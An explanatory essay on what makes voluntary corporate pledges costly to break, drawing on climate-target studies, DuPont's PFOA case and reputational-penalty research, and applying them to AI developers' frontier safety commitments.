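# What makes voluntary corporate pledges costly to break: evidence from other industries and its use for AI safety commitments

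## What a corporate pledge is and when it counts as broken

A corporate pledge is a company's public promise to do, or not to do, something that the law does not require of it. Companies have pledged to cut their carbon emissions, to stop buying eggs from caged hens, to leave a newspaper's editors alone after a takeover and, more recently, to hold back AI models that they cannot make safe. Such pledges are common among large firms. In 2025, 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a climate target, but only 34% of those in the broader Russell 3000 index did, according to *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026). A company keeps its pledge either because it wants to or because breaking it would have consequences, such as losing a customer, forfeiting a deposit or facing a trustee with the votes to replace the board. Pledges differ greatly in how severe these consequences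 are, which matters once keeping the promise becomes expensive.

### Pledges, duties, forecasts and aspirations

An invented company, Harrow Paints, makes a pledge if it announces in 2025 that no paint it sells after 31 December 2028 will contain a certain solvent that the law allows. If parliament then bans the solvent from 2027, Harrow has a legal duty, and its pledge adds nothing except in countries the ban does not cover. If the chief executive had said only that she expected solvent use to halve by 2028, she would have made a forecast, which could turn out wrong without her breaking a promise. A statement that Harrow strives to be the cleanest paint maker in the country is an aspiration, and no event could show that the company had failed at it.

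Careful readers can mostly make these distinctions in real announcements, even though the wording often blurs them. Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Green Pledges*, searched 44,605 news articles for climate promises by American companies. They counted only new, clear and actionable commitments to cut a firm's direct emissions significantly, and excluded restatements of existing goals. They sorted the articles with a language model, whose labels agreed with those of human readers 91% of the time on a sample of 1,000.

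### Three ways to fail

A miss is a company's failure to do what it promised by the date it promised. Harrow would miss its pledge if a third of its tins still contained the solvent in January 2029. A retreat is an open weakening or cancellation of a pledge before it falls due. Harrow would be retreating if it announced in 2027 that the new date was 2033, or that industrial coatings no longer counted. In a quiet withdrawal, a company stops mentioning or reporting on a pledge without announcing its outcome. Harrow would do this if it printed a progress figure in its annual reports for 2025 and 2026, left the figure out in 2027, and never mentioned the solvent again.

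A miss clearly breaks the pledge. A retreat is more debatable because nothing is overdue yet, but a customer who chose Harrow because of the 2028 date has lost what Harrow promised. It seems fair to count a retreat as a break unless the company followed an amendment rule in the pledge, which sets out who may change the pledge, how and with what notice. If that rule lets the company change anything at will, though, the pledge commits it to very little. A quiet withdrawal is the hardest to judge because the company may have missed its target, abandoned the effort or, occasionally, succeeded without saying so.

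According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), Finnair, Finland's national airline, had an emissions target for 2020 but did not mention it in its financial statements when that year came. The statements instead contained two new targets, to cut emissions by roughly half by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Finnair was one of many such firms. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracked 1,041 firms whose emissions targets ended in 2020, using the firms' own yearly answers to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate disclosures. It classed 633 firms as having achieved their targets because their last reports claimed completion. Another 88 failed, meaning that they were still reporting after the deadline and had fallen short. The other 320 had targets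 that disappeared, meaning that the firms stopped reporting on them earlier, with the work unfinished. Quiet withdrawal was therefore more than three times as common in this data as an acknowledged shortfall.

Some of the 320 firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. But among firms whose vanished target was absolute, and so could be compared with disclosed emissions, 63.2% would have missed it. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020. Targets also disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because firms there face more pressure to deliver, and so lose less by no longer mentioning a target than by openly missing it.

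### Why a company would bind itself

A company can sometimes benefit from making its own pledge expensive to break. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) showed how in *An Essay on Bargaining*, using the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows how much the buyer values it and holds out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees this, the sensible course is to accept $16,000, so the buyer gains by giving up his option to pay more.

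Schelling described two other ways for the buyer to commit to his limit. He might send an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, or he might declare his limit so publicly that paying more would ruin his reputation as a bargainer. The seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet, so who can release the buyer matters as much as the size of the forfeit. A public declaration puts the buyer's reputation at stake only if others learn both what he said and what he finally paid. Quiet withdrawal from a public pledge protects a company's reputation by keeping the outcome hidden.

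The house buyer binds himself to squeeze an opponent, whereas a company making a pledge usually wants to win somebody's trust. Schelling's essay covers this case too, with the example of the right to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of corporations. Without that right, a company could hardly borrow or sign a contract, because nobody could hold it to its word. Harrow is in the same position with a hospital group that plans to repaint its wards in 2029 and wants no solvent in them. The hospitals can sign now if dropping the pledge would hurt Harrow, but they have good reason to wait if Harrow can drop it without consequence. A chemist deciding whether to leave a safer job for Harrow's research laboratory would reason in much the same way.

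Lenders may also care. In *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, Kacperczyk and Peydró found that after banks committed to carbon neutrality, their high-emitting borrowers received less credit and their low-emitting borrowers received more. Because this finding is about borrowers' emissions rather than their promises, it gives a company a reason to pledge only if its bank will believe the pledge.

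The evidence on how shareholders react to climate pledges is mixed. Bauer and colleagues found that share prices rose by an average of 0.14–0.34% after a pledge. Ambitious pledges and those with investment plans moved prices, but weak or unspecific ones did not. Jiang and colleagues found no significant price reaction to the announcement of the 2020 targets, though media sentiment and environmental ratings improved. They had usable price data on announcements for only 90 firms, probably too few to detect an effect that small, whereas Bauer and colleagues had 7,166 pledge events.

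A company may also hope that a pledge will persuade a government to regulate less strictly or later. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2025) found that corporate climate commitments were less common in countries whose governments had made national commitments. This is consistent with the idea that companies make pledges where the government has not, but other explanations are possible.

Whatever its motive, a company gets much of the reward when it announces the pledge and bears the cost of keeping it later. After the announcement, the company is better off breaking the pledge whenever doing so would save more than it would cost.

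### Where the evidence comes from

Climate targets are the most common type of pledge and the easiest to assess, since many specify a number and a year. They are limited as evidence because most companies set them alone, with little except reputation to hold them to their word. They show what happens to pledges without strong enforcers, meaning courts, lenders, trade bodies or anyone else who can penalize a breach.

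Industry codes are promises that competitors make together, often through a trade body and often after an accident or scandal has damaged all of them. Chemical makers have the Responsible Care programme, American nuclear operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and companies in food, clothing and mining have also signed codes. Rivals do much of the monitoring under these codes. They know the business better than any outsider and suffer when one of them has an accident, but they also have reasons to be lenient with one another.

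Bonds, charters and trusts come closest to Schelling's forfeit and his agent with fixed instructions. A company can issue a sustainability-linked bond, on which it pays more if it misses a stated target, or deposit money with a third party who keeps or spends it if the company fails to do what it promised. It can also write a public purpose into its charter, or give votes to trustees who must consent before it changes course. These arrangements are rarer than climate targets and their terms vary, so it is hard to average across them. But the penalty or veto is written down, so researchers can ask whether the penalty was large enough and whether anyone used the veto.

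AI developers began making pledges in earnest in July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments to the US government. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), range from checkable to aspirational. The companies promised to publish a report, including the safety evaluations they had carried out, for every significant new public release of a model more powerful than the existing frontier, and anyone can check whether such a report exists. They also promised to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, an aspiration they already had strong commercial reasons to pursue. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covered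 substantially the same issues. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Ten months later, 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, signed up to a more demanding text at a summit in Seoul (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). That text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. Each company assesses for itself whether it has kept the risk below its thresholds. The text also allows a company's approach to "evolve", provided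 that the company publishes the change and its reasons. This amendment rule is loose enough that a company could weaken its approach a great deal and still comply.

The signatories agreed to put the details into frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI had adopted one, its Preparedness Framework, the year before. Most of the field's specific promises are in these frameworks, and developers have since rewritten several of the frameworks.

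### What a kept pledge can prove

Suppose Harrow meets its 2028 date. If a cheaper substitute for the solvent appeared in 2026, Harrow would have switched anyway, and the pledge made no difference. If the substitute adds 40 pence to a litre while a rival goes on selling the old paint for less, Harrow faced commercial pressure. A company faces such pressure when keeping its pledge means losing money, market share or political favour that it would save by breaking the pledge. A pledge has held under pressure only if the company kept it when breaking it would have been better for the company in the short run. We can't learn anything about a pledge's design if it has never met such pressure, however many years it has stood.

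A high rate of kept pledges may mean only that the pledges were easy. Political scientists have debated the same problem with treaties. In the early 1990s, several scholars observed that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign, with hardly any enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district and in one without cuts, finds few in either, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, and states can likewise choose easy treaties. Downs and colleagues therefore proposed judging a treaty by its depth, the difference between what it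 requires and what the state would have done without it. Companies are not states, and they can be sued, but they also choose what to promise.

Nobody observes what a company would have done without its pledge, so researchers usually have to infer the pledge's depth and the pressure behind it. Comparing industries is one rough way to do this. Jiang and colleagues found the lowest achievement rates in materials and energy, and among the highest in health care and finance, where there is less carbon to cut. In energy, only two firms recorded a failure, while about 39% of the targets disappeared. One would expect this pattern if pledges with little pressure behind them survive where they are easy to keep.

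A second difficulty is that companies that pledge differ from companies that don't. Bauer and colleagues found that five years after a pledge, American firms' emissions were about 14% lower than those of firms that hadn't pledged. They don't attribute this difference to the pledge, which they think reveals what the firm already privately knew about its future emissions. Studies also disagree about which companies pledge. In Bauer and colleagues' American data, pledging firms are larger and dirtier, whereas Bolton and Kacperczyk, looking across countries, found that firms with lower emissions were more likely to commit. A result from one group may not apply to the other.

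In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether states comply with a treaty because it binds them or because of the conditions that led them to sign, an effect known as screening. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can do both, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. That seems right, and it holds for companies as well. But screening is of limited use to someone drafting a pledge for a company that may later wish it had not signed. The informative cases for that drafter are those in which breaking the promise had come to serve the company's interest.

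Kept pledges are much easier to find than those that disappeared. Of the firms that Jiang and colleagues studied, 12 issued press releases about the outcome of their 2020 targets, and all 12 had succeeded. The press covered 48 firms that achieved their targets, three that failed and none whose targets disappeared. A researcher who relied on news reports would have found a success rate of 94%. The rate falls to 88% when every achieved and failed target in the CDP data is counted, and to 61% when the disappeared targets are added to the total. The true rate may be lower still, because the study left out firms that had stopped reporting to CDP.

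This bias is easier to avoid with the AI commitments because the first signatories (seven companies in July 2023 and 16 in May 2024) are publicly known. A count that starts from those lists, instead of from the promises that companies still advertise, will include the companies that stopped mentioning their pledges.

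## Working out whether breaking a pledge would pay

A company under commercial pressure can compare what it would gain by breaking its pledge with what it would probably lose. The comparison involves only a few quantities, though some are hard to estimate.

### The break-even condition

Let G be the money that the company would gain by breaking its pledge, for example by going back to a cheaper ingredient. F is the direct penalty, such as a fine, damages or a forfeited deposit. L is the value today of the business that the company would lose in later years because others trust it less. The company collects G whether or not anyone finds out. It suffers F and L only if outsiders notice the breach and can prove it, which happens with probability p. Its expected cost is therefore p(F + L), and breaking the pledge pays when

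G > p(F + L)

To work out L, suppose that the company loses a profit of R every year, starting next year. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, so each year of waiting multiplies its value by a discount factor, d. If d is 0.9, a dollar of profit next year is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents. The total loss is Rd + Rd² + Rd³ and so on without end. Multiplying that series by d gives the same series without its first term, so L − dL = Rd, and

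L = R × d/(1 − d)

When d is 0.9 the fraction equals 9, so a permanent loss of business costs the company nine times the yearly loss.

Suppose a company would gain $300m by breaking its pledge. The direct penalty, F, is $20m, the lost profit is $50m a year and d is 0.9. L is then $450m, and a proven breach costs the company $470m in total. If the chance of proof is 0.3, the expected cost is only $141m and the company breaks the pledge, but at 0.8 the expected cost is $376m and the company keeps it. The break-even chance is 300/470, or about 0.64. If the drafter couldn't raise the chance of proof above 0.3, deterring the breach would take total penalties of $1bn, so F would have to rise from $20m to $550m. Paying for inspections to raise the chance of proof would probably be cheaper.

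The condition assumes that the company is indifferent to risk and that its managers care only about money. Some managers do keep expensive promises because they gave their word, but their successors may not feel bound by them.

### What can tip the balance

Even with a 0.8 chance of proof, the pledge in this example is fragile. If a rival's success raises the gain from breaking it to $500m, breaking it pays even if proof is certain, because a proven breach costs only $470m.

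A chief executive who will leave in two years, and who cares only about profits until then, counts $85.5m of lost business instead of $450m. Her expected cost of breaking the pledge is about $84m. The risk of bankruptcy has a similar effect. If the company has only an even chance of surviving each year, a dollar of next year's profit is worth 45 cents to it now, and the lost business, L, shrinks to $41m. A court may also find nothing left to collect, and breaking the pledge may keep the company in business.

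| Situation | Gain from breaking | Expected cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of proof | $300m | $141m | breaks |
| 80% chance of proof | $300m | $376m | holds |
| 80%, with a larger gain | $500m | $376m | breaks |
| 80%, chief executive leaving in two years | $300m | $84m | breaks |
| 80%, even odds of surviving each year | $300m | $49m | breaks |

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) applies nearly the same inequality to a real decision. By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, was toxic and accumulated in human blood. That year its executives learned that PFOA had entered the drinking water of nearby communities. An incinerator would have cost $1m to build and $1m a year to run, but they went on without one and doubled production.

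Shapira and Zingales put the total cost of the incinerator at $18.8m in 1984 dollars. DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1bn in settlements and related costs, mostly in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 1984 interest rates, those payments were worth only about $100m when the executives met. Leaving reputation aside, doing without the incinerator had the lower expected cost as long as the executives put the chance of detection below 19%.

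Nobody knows how likely the executives thought it was that DuPont would be held accountable for the pollution, but there are reasons to think they considered it unlikely. Shapira and Zingales argue that it happened only because several unlikely events coincided. They also cite a partial amnesty in 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency let chemical companies report risks late without full sanctions. The companies filed 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. The executives also had little to fear personally. When the news broke, those involved in the 1980s had died or retired, or went unmentioned in the press.

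DuPont's case concerns pollution, but delay would shrink the penalty for a broken pledge in the same way. The case also complicates the formula, because p can depend on F. Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier sanctions may give companies more reason to suppress damaging information. Raising the penalty without improving the checks may therefore lower the chance of proof.

### Future profits, hostages and signals

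The term L comes from an old idea about repeat business, which Klein and Leffler (1981) developed for product quality in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. In their model, no court enforces promises. If a firm sells worse goods than it promised, customers instantly tell one another, and nobody buys from that firm on trust again.

The threat of losing customers does not deter a firm from cheating if competition has pushed prices down to the cost of production, because the firm makes no profit on future sales anyway. It earns more by passing off low-quality goods as high-quality ones once. Klein and Leffler concluded that a firm keeps its promise only if it earns a continuing profit worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. Customers provide that profit by paying more than the competitive price. The firm also has more to lose if it has spent money on things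 it cannot resell, such as brand advertising.

R therefore has to be lost profit, not lost sales. A company with thin margins loses little profit if it becomes notorious, while one that earns a lot from loyal customers has more to lose. Real customers also forget, and new ones arrive who never heard about the breach, so more profit has to be at stake to deter a breach than in Klein and Leffler's market.

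When future profits are too small to deter a company from breaking its pledge, the company can put something else at risk. The economist Oliver Williamson called this a hostage in a 1983 article on credible commitments. For example, a supplier may hesitate to build a plant that only one customer can use, because the customer could later walk away. The customer can reassure the supplier by posting a bond, or by buying equipment of its own that would be worthless if the deal ended. In the formula, a hostage raises F. It works best when it is valuable to the company that gives it but of little use to the holder, because a holder who wants to keep it has a reason to allege a breach.

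A hostage can also reveal what a company privately expects to do. Suppose two companies could each win $50m of extra business by making a pledge backed by a $200m forfeit. One thinks it has a 10% chance of having to pay, so the pledge has an expected cost of $20m and is worth making. The other puts its chance at 50%, which gives an expected cost of $100m, so it does not pledge. Customers can then tell which company is more confident of keeping its word. With a forfeit of $20m, both companies would pledge and customers could not tell them apart. This reasoning fits the finding by Bauer and colleagues that share prices did not respond to weak or unspecific climate pledges.

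### When the holder of the penalty would rather settle

A large penalty can fail to deter a company if the party that holds it agrees to waive it. Suppose that a company has deposited $400m with its main customer and will forfeit the money if it breaks its pledge. Breaking the pledge would save the company $300m and harm the customer by $50m. The company would lose money by forfeiting the deposit, but it can offer the customer $150m to cancel the arrangement. The company would then gain $150m and the customer $100m, so both have reason to agree. Any payment between $50m and $300m would leave both better off. The bet that Schelling's house buyer made has the same weakness.

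The problem is worse when a pledge protects people outside the arrangement. If breaking the pledge would pollute a river that the customer never uses, the customer loses nothing and might consent in return for a small payment, while the people who live beside the river have no say.

Holders may also waive a penalty after a breach because enforcing it would hurt them. A bank may not want to push a struggling borrower into default, and a customer with only one possible supplier can't easily leave. The probability p should therefore cover every step from noticing the breach to imposing the penalty. If outsiders can prove 80% of breaches but the holder acts on only half of those, p is 0.4. The expected cost in the first example then falls from $376m to $188m, so the company breaks its pledge.

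A drafter can make a pledge harder to waive by requiring many holders to agree, or by choosing a holder with a legal duty to the people the pledge protects. Either choice also makes the pledge harder to change for a good reason.

### How large reputational penalties are

Lost business makes up $450m of the $470m penalty in the worked example, so the result depends heavily on whether reputational penalties are really that large. Economists usually estimate these penalties by measuring how much a company's stock market value falls on news of wrongdoing, beyond what the wider market would explain. They then subtract fines, damages and other legal costs, and treat the rest as business that investors expect the company to lose.

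Estimated losses for companies caught in accounting fraud are very large. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 American enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation that began between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss was a correction, since the false accounts had inflated the share price. Expected legal penalties explained another 9% of the loss. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, which was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. This reputational loss tended to be larger at firms that relied more on informal understandings with their trading partners.

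Companies that break environmental laws seem to lose little beyond their legal costs. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that share prices fell after violations, but by amounts similar to the legal penalties. The asset manager Mirova gives the details in a summary with the same title. The sample contained 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and share values fell by an average of 1.69% when an allegation was first reported. In the 148 cases with penalty data, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the share price loss averaged 0.62%. When cases that the press first reported at settlement were excluded, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, a share not statistically distinguishable from zero.

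A later study found no sign of a larger reputational penalty, although public attitudes to pollution may have hardened since 2000. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the original result and then repeated the analysis with more recent violations. Share prices fell less than in the original study, and the average reputational penalty was still insignificant. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent.

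The likely explanation is that a company's trading partners punish it much more for harming them than for harming other people. An earlier version of the environmental study, Karpoff, Lott and Rankine's *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (1999), gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping hurts fishermen downstream, but they buy nothing from the company, so they have no business to withdraw. Its customers could leave, but the quality of the plating has not changed, so they have little reason to. By contrast, an investor who learns that a company's accounts were false has good reason to doubt the next set.

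Fraud and pollution differ in other ways too, so a comparison within a single system of regulation is more convincing. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used British cases from 2001 to 2011, when the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange generally announced a case only once, at the end, together with the size of the penalty. American cases usually come out in stages over several years, which makes the effect of each announcement hard to isolate.

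Armour and colleagues started with 341 cases and kept the 40 that involved listed companies, an exact penalty and no earlier leak or confounding news. In the 26 cases that harmed customers or investors, for example through mis-selling, share prices fell by 2.62% over three days. In the 14 that harmed others, for example through weak checks on money laundering, prices rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%. Across the whole sample, reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines. The sample is small, and 29 of the companies were financial firms, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

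Some of these estimates may be too high. Researchers count any loss that legal costs and accounting corrections don't explain as reputational, so errors in measuring those costs and corrections also affect the estimate of reputational loss. Armour and colleagues note that Haslem, Hutton and Smith found smaller reputational losses in a large sample of corporate lawsuits, perhaps because the sample included less serious cases. All of these studies concern breaches of law or regulation, where an official body usually makes the accusation. When a company breaks a voluntary pledge, there may be no such body to accuse it, which probably makes both proof and punishment less likely.

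If Harrow Paints kept the solvent in its paint and the fumes gave nurses headaches, the hospitals would have a strong reason to change supplier. If the solvent harmed only people living near Harrow's factory, the evidence suggests that most buyers would stay. Many corporate pledges mainly protect people who do no business with the company. Climate targets are one example, and Jiang and colleagues saw no significant market reaction when firms missed theirs. A promise to hold back a dangerous AI model also protects many people who are not the developer's customers.

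A cautious drafter would set L close to zero. With a gain of $300m and a 0.8 chance of proof, the direct penalty would then have to exceed $375m. By comparison, a step-up of a quarter of a percentage point on a $1bn sustainability-linked bond costs the issuer $2.5m a year. Armour and colleagues similarly argued in a VoxEU column that official penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties.

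The drafter can also try to turn a promise about third parties into a promise to trading partners. Harrow could write the solvent limit into its contract with the hospitals, so that exceeding the limit would cheat the hospitals themselves. It could also report its progress to investors alongside its accounts. A false report might bring some of the distrust that follows financial fraud, though none of these studies tested that directly.

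### Rigid pledges and escape clauses

A severe penalty for breaking a pledge can also do harm. Harrow might discover in 2028 that the only substitute for its solvent causes asthma, or a fire might destroy the one factory that makes the substitute. A penalty large enough to stop Harrow from breaking its pledge for profit would also push it to keep the pledge in cases like these, when nearly everyone would prefer that it didn't. A company that foresees this will promise less, or nothing at all. This is a serious objection to rigid pledges, and careful drafting only partly answers it.

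The usual answer is an escape clause, fixed in advance, that sets out when the company may depart from the pledge and what it must do in return. It works best if outsiders can verify the triggering event and the company cannot bring it about, as with "if a public health agency finds the substitute more hazardous than the solvent". If the clause said "if commercially necessary", Harrow could invoke it whenever the pledge became expensive. A clause that excuses the company when its rivals do not follow suit is harder to judge. The pledge may achieve little if everyone else carries on as before, but the clause releases the company just when commercial pressure begins.

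Charging a company for using an escape clause can discourage abuse. Suppose a one-year delay would save the company $30m in an ordinary year but $500m in the year of a fire at its only supplier. With a $100m fee, the company would keep to its date in ordinary years and delay after the fire. But if a rival's success made the same delay worth $300m, the company would pay the fee and delay then too. The clause therefore also needs an outsider to confirm that the fire happened. It should also limit the length of the delay, so that the company cannot use a temporary exception to abandon the pledge.

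A well-drafted clause also protects the reputation of a company that has a good excuse for breaking its pledge. Without such a clause, customers may be unable to tell a company that has suffered a disaster from one that has changed its mind, and they may punish both or neither. No drafter can list every event that might justify a change, so the pledge also needs an amendment rule, preferably one that requires the consent of someone who would not gain if the pledge were broken.

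### Five questions for judging a pledge

Anyone can ask these questions about a pledge without knowing the exact value of any term in the formula. The answers here are for Harrow's original solvent pledge.

1. Can outsiders recognise a breach? They can, because a laboratory can test a tin of paint, although Harrow might argue about whether an industrial coating counts as paint.
2. Who will notice? A rival or a hospital might test the paint, but the pledge gives nobody the job of doing so.
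3. What does a breach cost the company, compared with what it would gain in a bad year? Harrow has put down no deposit, so the cost is whatever business it would lose. That could be substantial if the solvent harms its customers, and close to nothing if it harms only the factory's neighbours.
4. Who enforces the penalty, and would they rather settle? The hospitals could buy elsewhere, but they may not bother if Harrow is much cheaper.
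5. Who can amend the pledge? Harrow can, on any day before the deadline and without asking anyone.

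## Wording a pledge so that a miss can be seen

Outsiders can check Harrow's solvent pledge by testing its paint. They often can't find out whether a company met its emissions target, even though most targets give a percentage and a year. A target can still leave the company free to choose which emissions it counts, move the date, or say nothing when the date comes. Misses are harder to hide on pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens, because the test is simpler and campaigners track the pledges.

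### How the 2020 emissions targets ended

Jiang and colleagues counted 633 firms that achieved their 2020 targets, 88 that failed and 320 whose targets disappeared. They selected targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of the firm's base-year emissions in the target's category. All of the targets concerned scope 1 (emissions from the firm's own sites and vehicles) or scope 2 (emissions from producing the energy it buys). The study left out scope 3, the emissions of suppliers and customers, which firms control less and measure less consistently. The average target was a cut of about 24%. Together, the firms emitted 2.5bn tonnes directly in 2020, about 5% of the world's total.

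The firms reported their own results, but those that reported failure had cut their emissions less than those that reported success, which gives some reason to trust their reports. The rule for classifying firms, however, probably makes the record look better than it was. A firm that achieved one target and let another disappear counted as a success, so the 320 include only firms with no achieved or failed target. The failed targets were no more demanding than the others, so excessive ambition does not seem to explain the failures.

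The disappeared targets are hard to judge as a group, and some were replaced by stricter ones. The firms that dropped them cut emissions about as fast as the firms that met their targets, but had more often fallen behind schedule in earlier years. Someone reading a single firm's reports would have had trouble telling whether it dropped a target to adopt a stricter one or to avoid reporting a miss, because it did not have to disclose its progress on the old target at that point.

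### The cost of admitting a miss

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets. Only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". In the other ten, readers had to compare the target with the result themselves.

The press covered three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three firms had admitted the miss plainly and were among the 16 that were fully candid. The press covered none of the other 72. Over the 12 trading days around the news stories, share prices fell by 5.8% at Kraft Heinz and 4.2% at FedEx, after adjusting for the wider market. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't establish that the publicity caused either result, but a manager who read about them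 would have little reason to be candid.

In their main comparisons, Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty for the typical firm that missed its target. They measured share prices and trading volumes over the three days around the release of the CDP data in October 2021, around the publication of sustainability reports, and around press coverage. They also compared firms that missed their targets with firms that met them, before and after the results came out. These comparisons covered media sentiment, environmental ratings and, for American firms, shareholder proposals. A further test did find that the rating agency MSCI gave lower environmental scores to firms that had missed unambitious targets. With only 88 failures, the study could have overlooked a small penalty, but it would probably have detected a large one.

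The press covered 89 firms when they announced their 2020 targets but only 51 when the targets ended. Announcements also improved media sentiment and environmental ratings, so a firm could benefit early and, if it fell short, avoid most of the embarrassment by keeping quiet.

Targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure (about a third of firms, compared with about a fifth elsewhere). Disclosure rules may lead firms to drop a target quietly rather than miss it openly. Alternatively, firms in countries without such rules may claim success on weaker evidence, in which case some of their achieved targets would not survive an inspection. The study cannot separate these explanations. It did find fewer disappearances in countries with a freer press and among firms whose emissions received more coverage, so scrutiny in general does not seem to make firms drop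 targets quietly. A law that requires a company to publish its emissions may still let it stop mentioning an old target, and a drafter can close that gap by including in the pledge a commitment to publish the outcome.

### Targets that change before they fall due

Many companies rewrite their targets long before they could be called missed. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) built a database from the public reports of 2,986 American listed companies between 2000 and 2024 for *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*. They avoided relying on CDP data because companies choose whether to answer its survey, and they found that the data omitted many targets, especially recent ones.

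*Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 83% of the companies in the database that had announced an emissions target revised it before the target year. About 42% of the revisions lowered the target's ambition, 15% raised it and 44% left it the same. Revisions that left ambition the same could still matter, since a company can keep its target percentage and change the deadline or the emissions it covers. The number of companies with targets also fell, from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024.

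Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) covers 1,957 large listed companies. By November 2026, 1,246 of them had a net zero target (a promise to cut emissions and balance whatever remains with removals), up from 417 in 2020. Most had a plan for carrying out the target (78%), but only 11% met all seven of the tracker's minimum criteria for a credible target, up from 7% a year earlier.

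A company can keep its net zero target but weaken what it promised to do along the way. The tracker's researchers examined this for the first time in 2026, at the world's 50 largest listed companies. They looked for weaker milestones, narrower coverage of emissions and commitments reworded as aspirations. More companies had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them. Most of the negative changes came after 2023, particularly at banks and other financial institutions and at oil and gas companies.

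*Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) collects examples of how companies disclose such changes. The changes count as retreats because the companies published them, but several were hard to find.

| Company | What changed | Where the change appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 2030 cut in carbon intensity went from 20% to 15–20%; 45% cut by 2035 dropped | Small print on page 49 of a sustainability report |
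| UBS | Target date moved from 2025 to 2035 | Page 44 of a sustainability report |
| HSBC | Net zero for operations, travel and supply chain moved from 2030 to 2050, with a 40% cut by 2030 | A web page |
| Wells Fargo | Scope 3 targets dropped | A drop-down section of a web page |
| Volvo | 2030 cut went from 75% to 65–75% | A press release |
| Tractor Supply | All climate targets dropped | The last point in a list of five |

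Shell at least printed the old figures beside the new ones on page 49, so readers could compare them. In 2024, the company gave two reasons for the change. It expected its electricity sales to grow more slowly than planned, which made the 2030 figure harder to reach, and it considered the pace of the energy transition too uncertain to keep a figure for 2035. Both reasons may be sincere, but the first followed from Shell's own choice about which businesses to expand, and Shell didn't need any outsider to agree that either reason justified the change.

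Shell's new 2030 target also shows that a pledge stated as a range commits a company only to the lower end. Shell can meet its target of a 15–20% cut by cutting 15%. Volvo's range has the same effect. Companies describe such changes in neutral language, which can hide this from a casual reader. Volvo called its change an "adjustment", while HSBC said it had "revisited" its target and UBS said it had "replaced" one.

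Some retreats from a pledge may leave the public better informed. In *Companies are not ditching net zero* (2024), Net Zero Tracker welcomed companies' withdrawal of carbon neutrality claims they could not support. A company that discovers it cannot keep a promise helps its customers by telling them early. That is a good reason to allow amendments, provided the company must announce them prominently and explain what it is giving up.

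An outside body can also record when a promise lapses. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) reviews companies' targets against international climate goals, and its *Target dashboard* lists companies that have set approved targets or committed to developing them. In March 2024 the SBTi marked the commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart, as removed because they had not set the promised targets in time. The label made these missed commitments public, though it didn't force the companies to cut emissions.

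### The trouble with 2050

A company that sets a distant deadline cannot miss it for decades. Most net zero targets are set for 2050, so a company that has done nothing by 2035 has not yet broken its pledge, and the executives who made the pledge will probably have left by the deadline.

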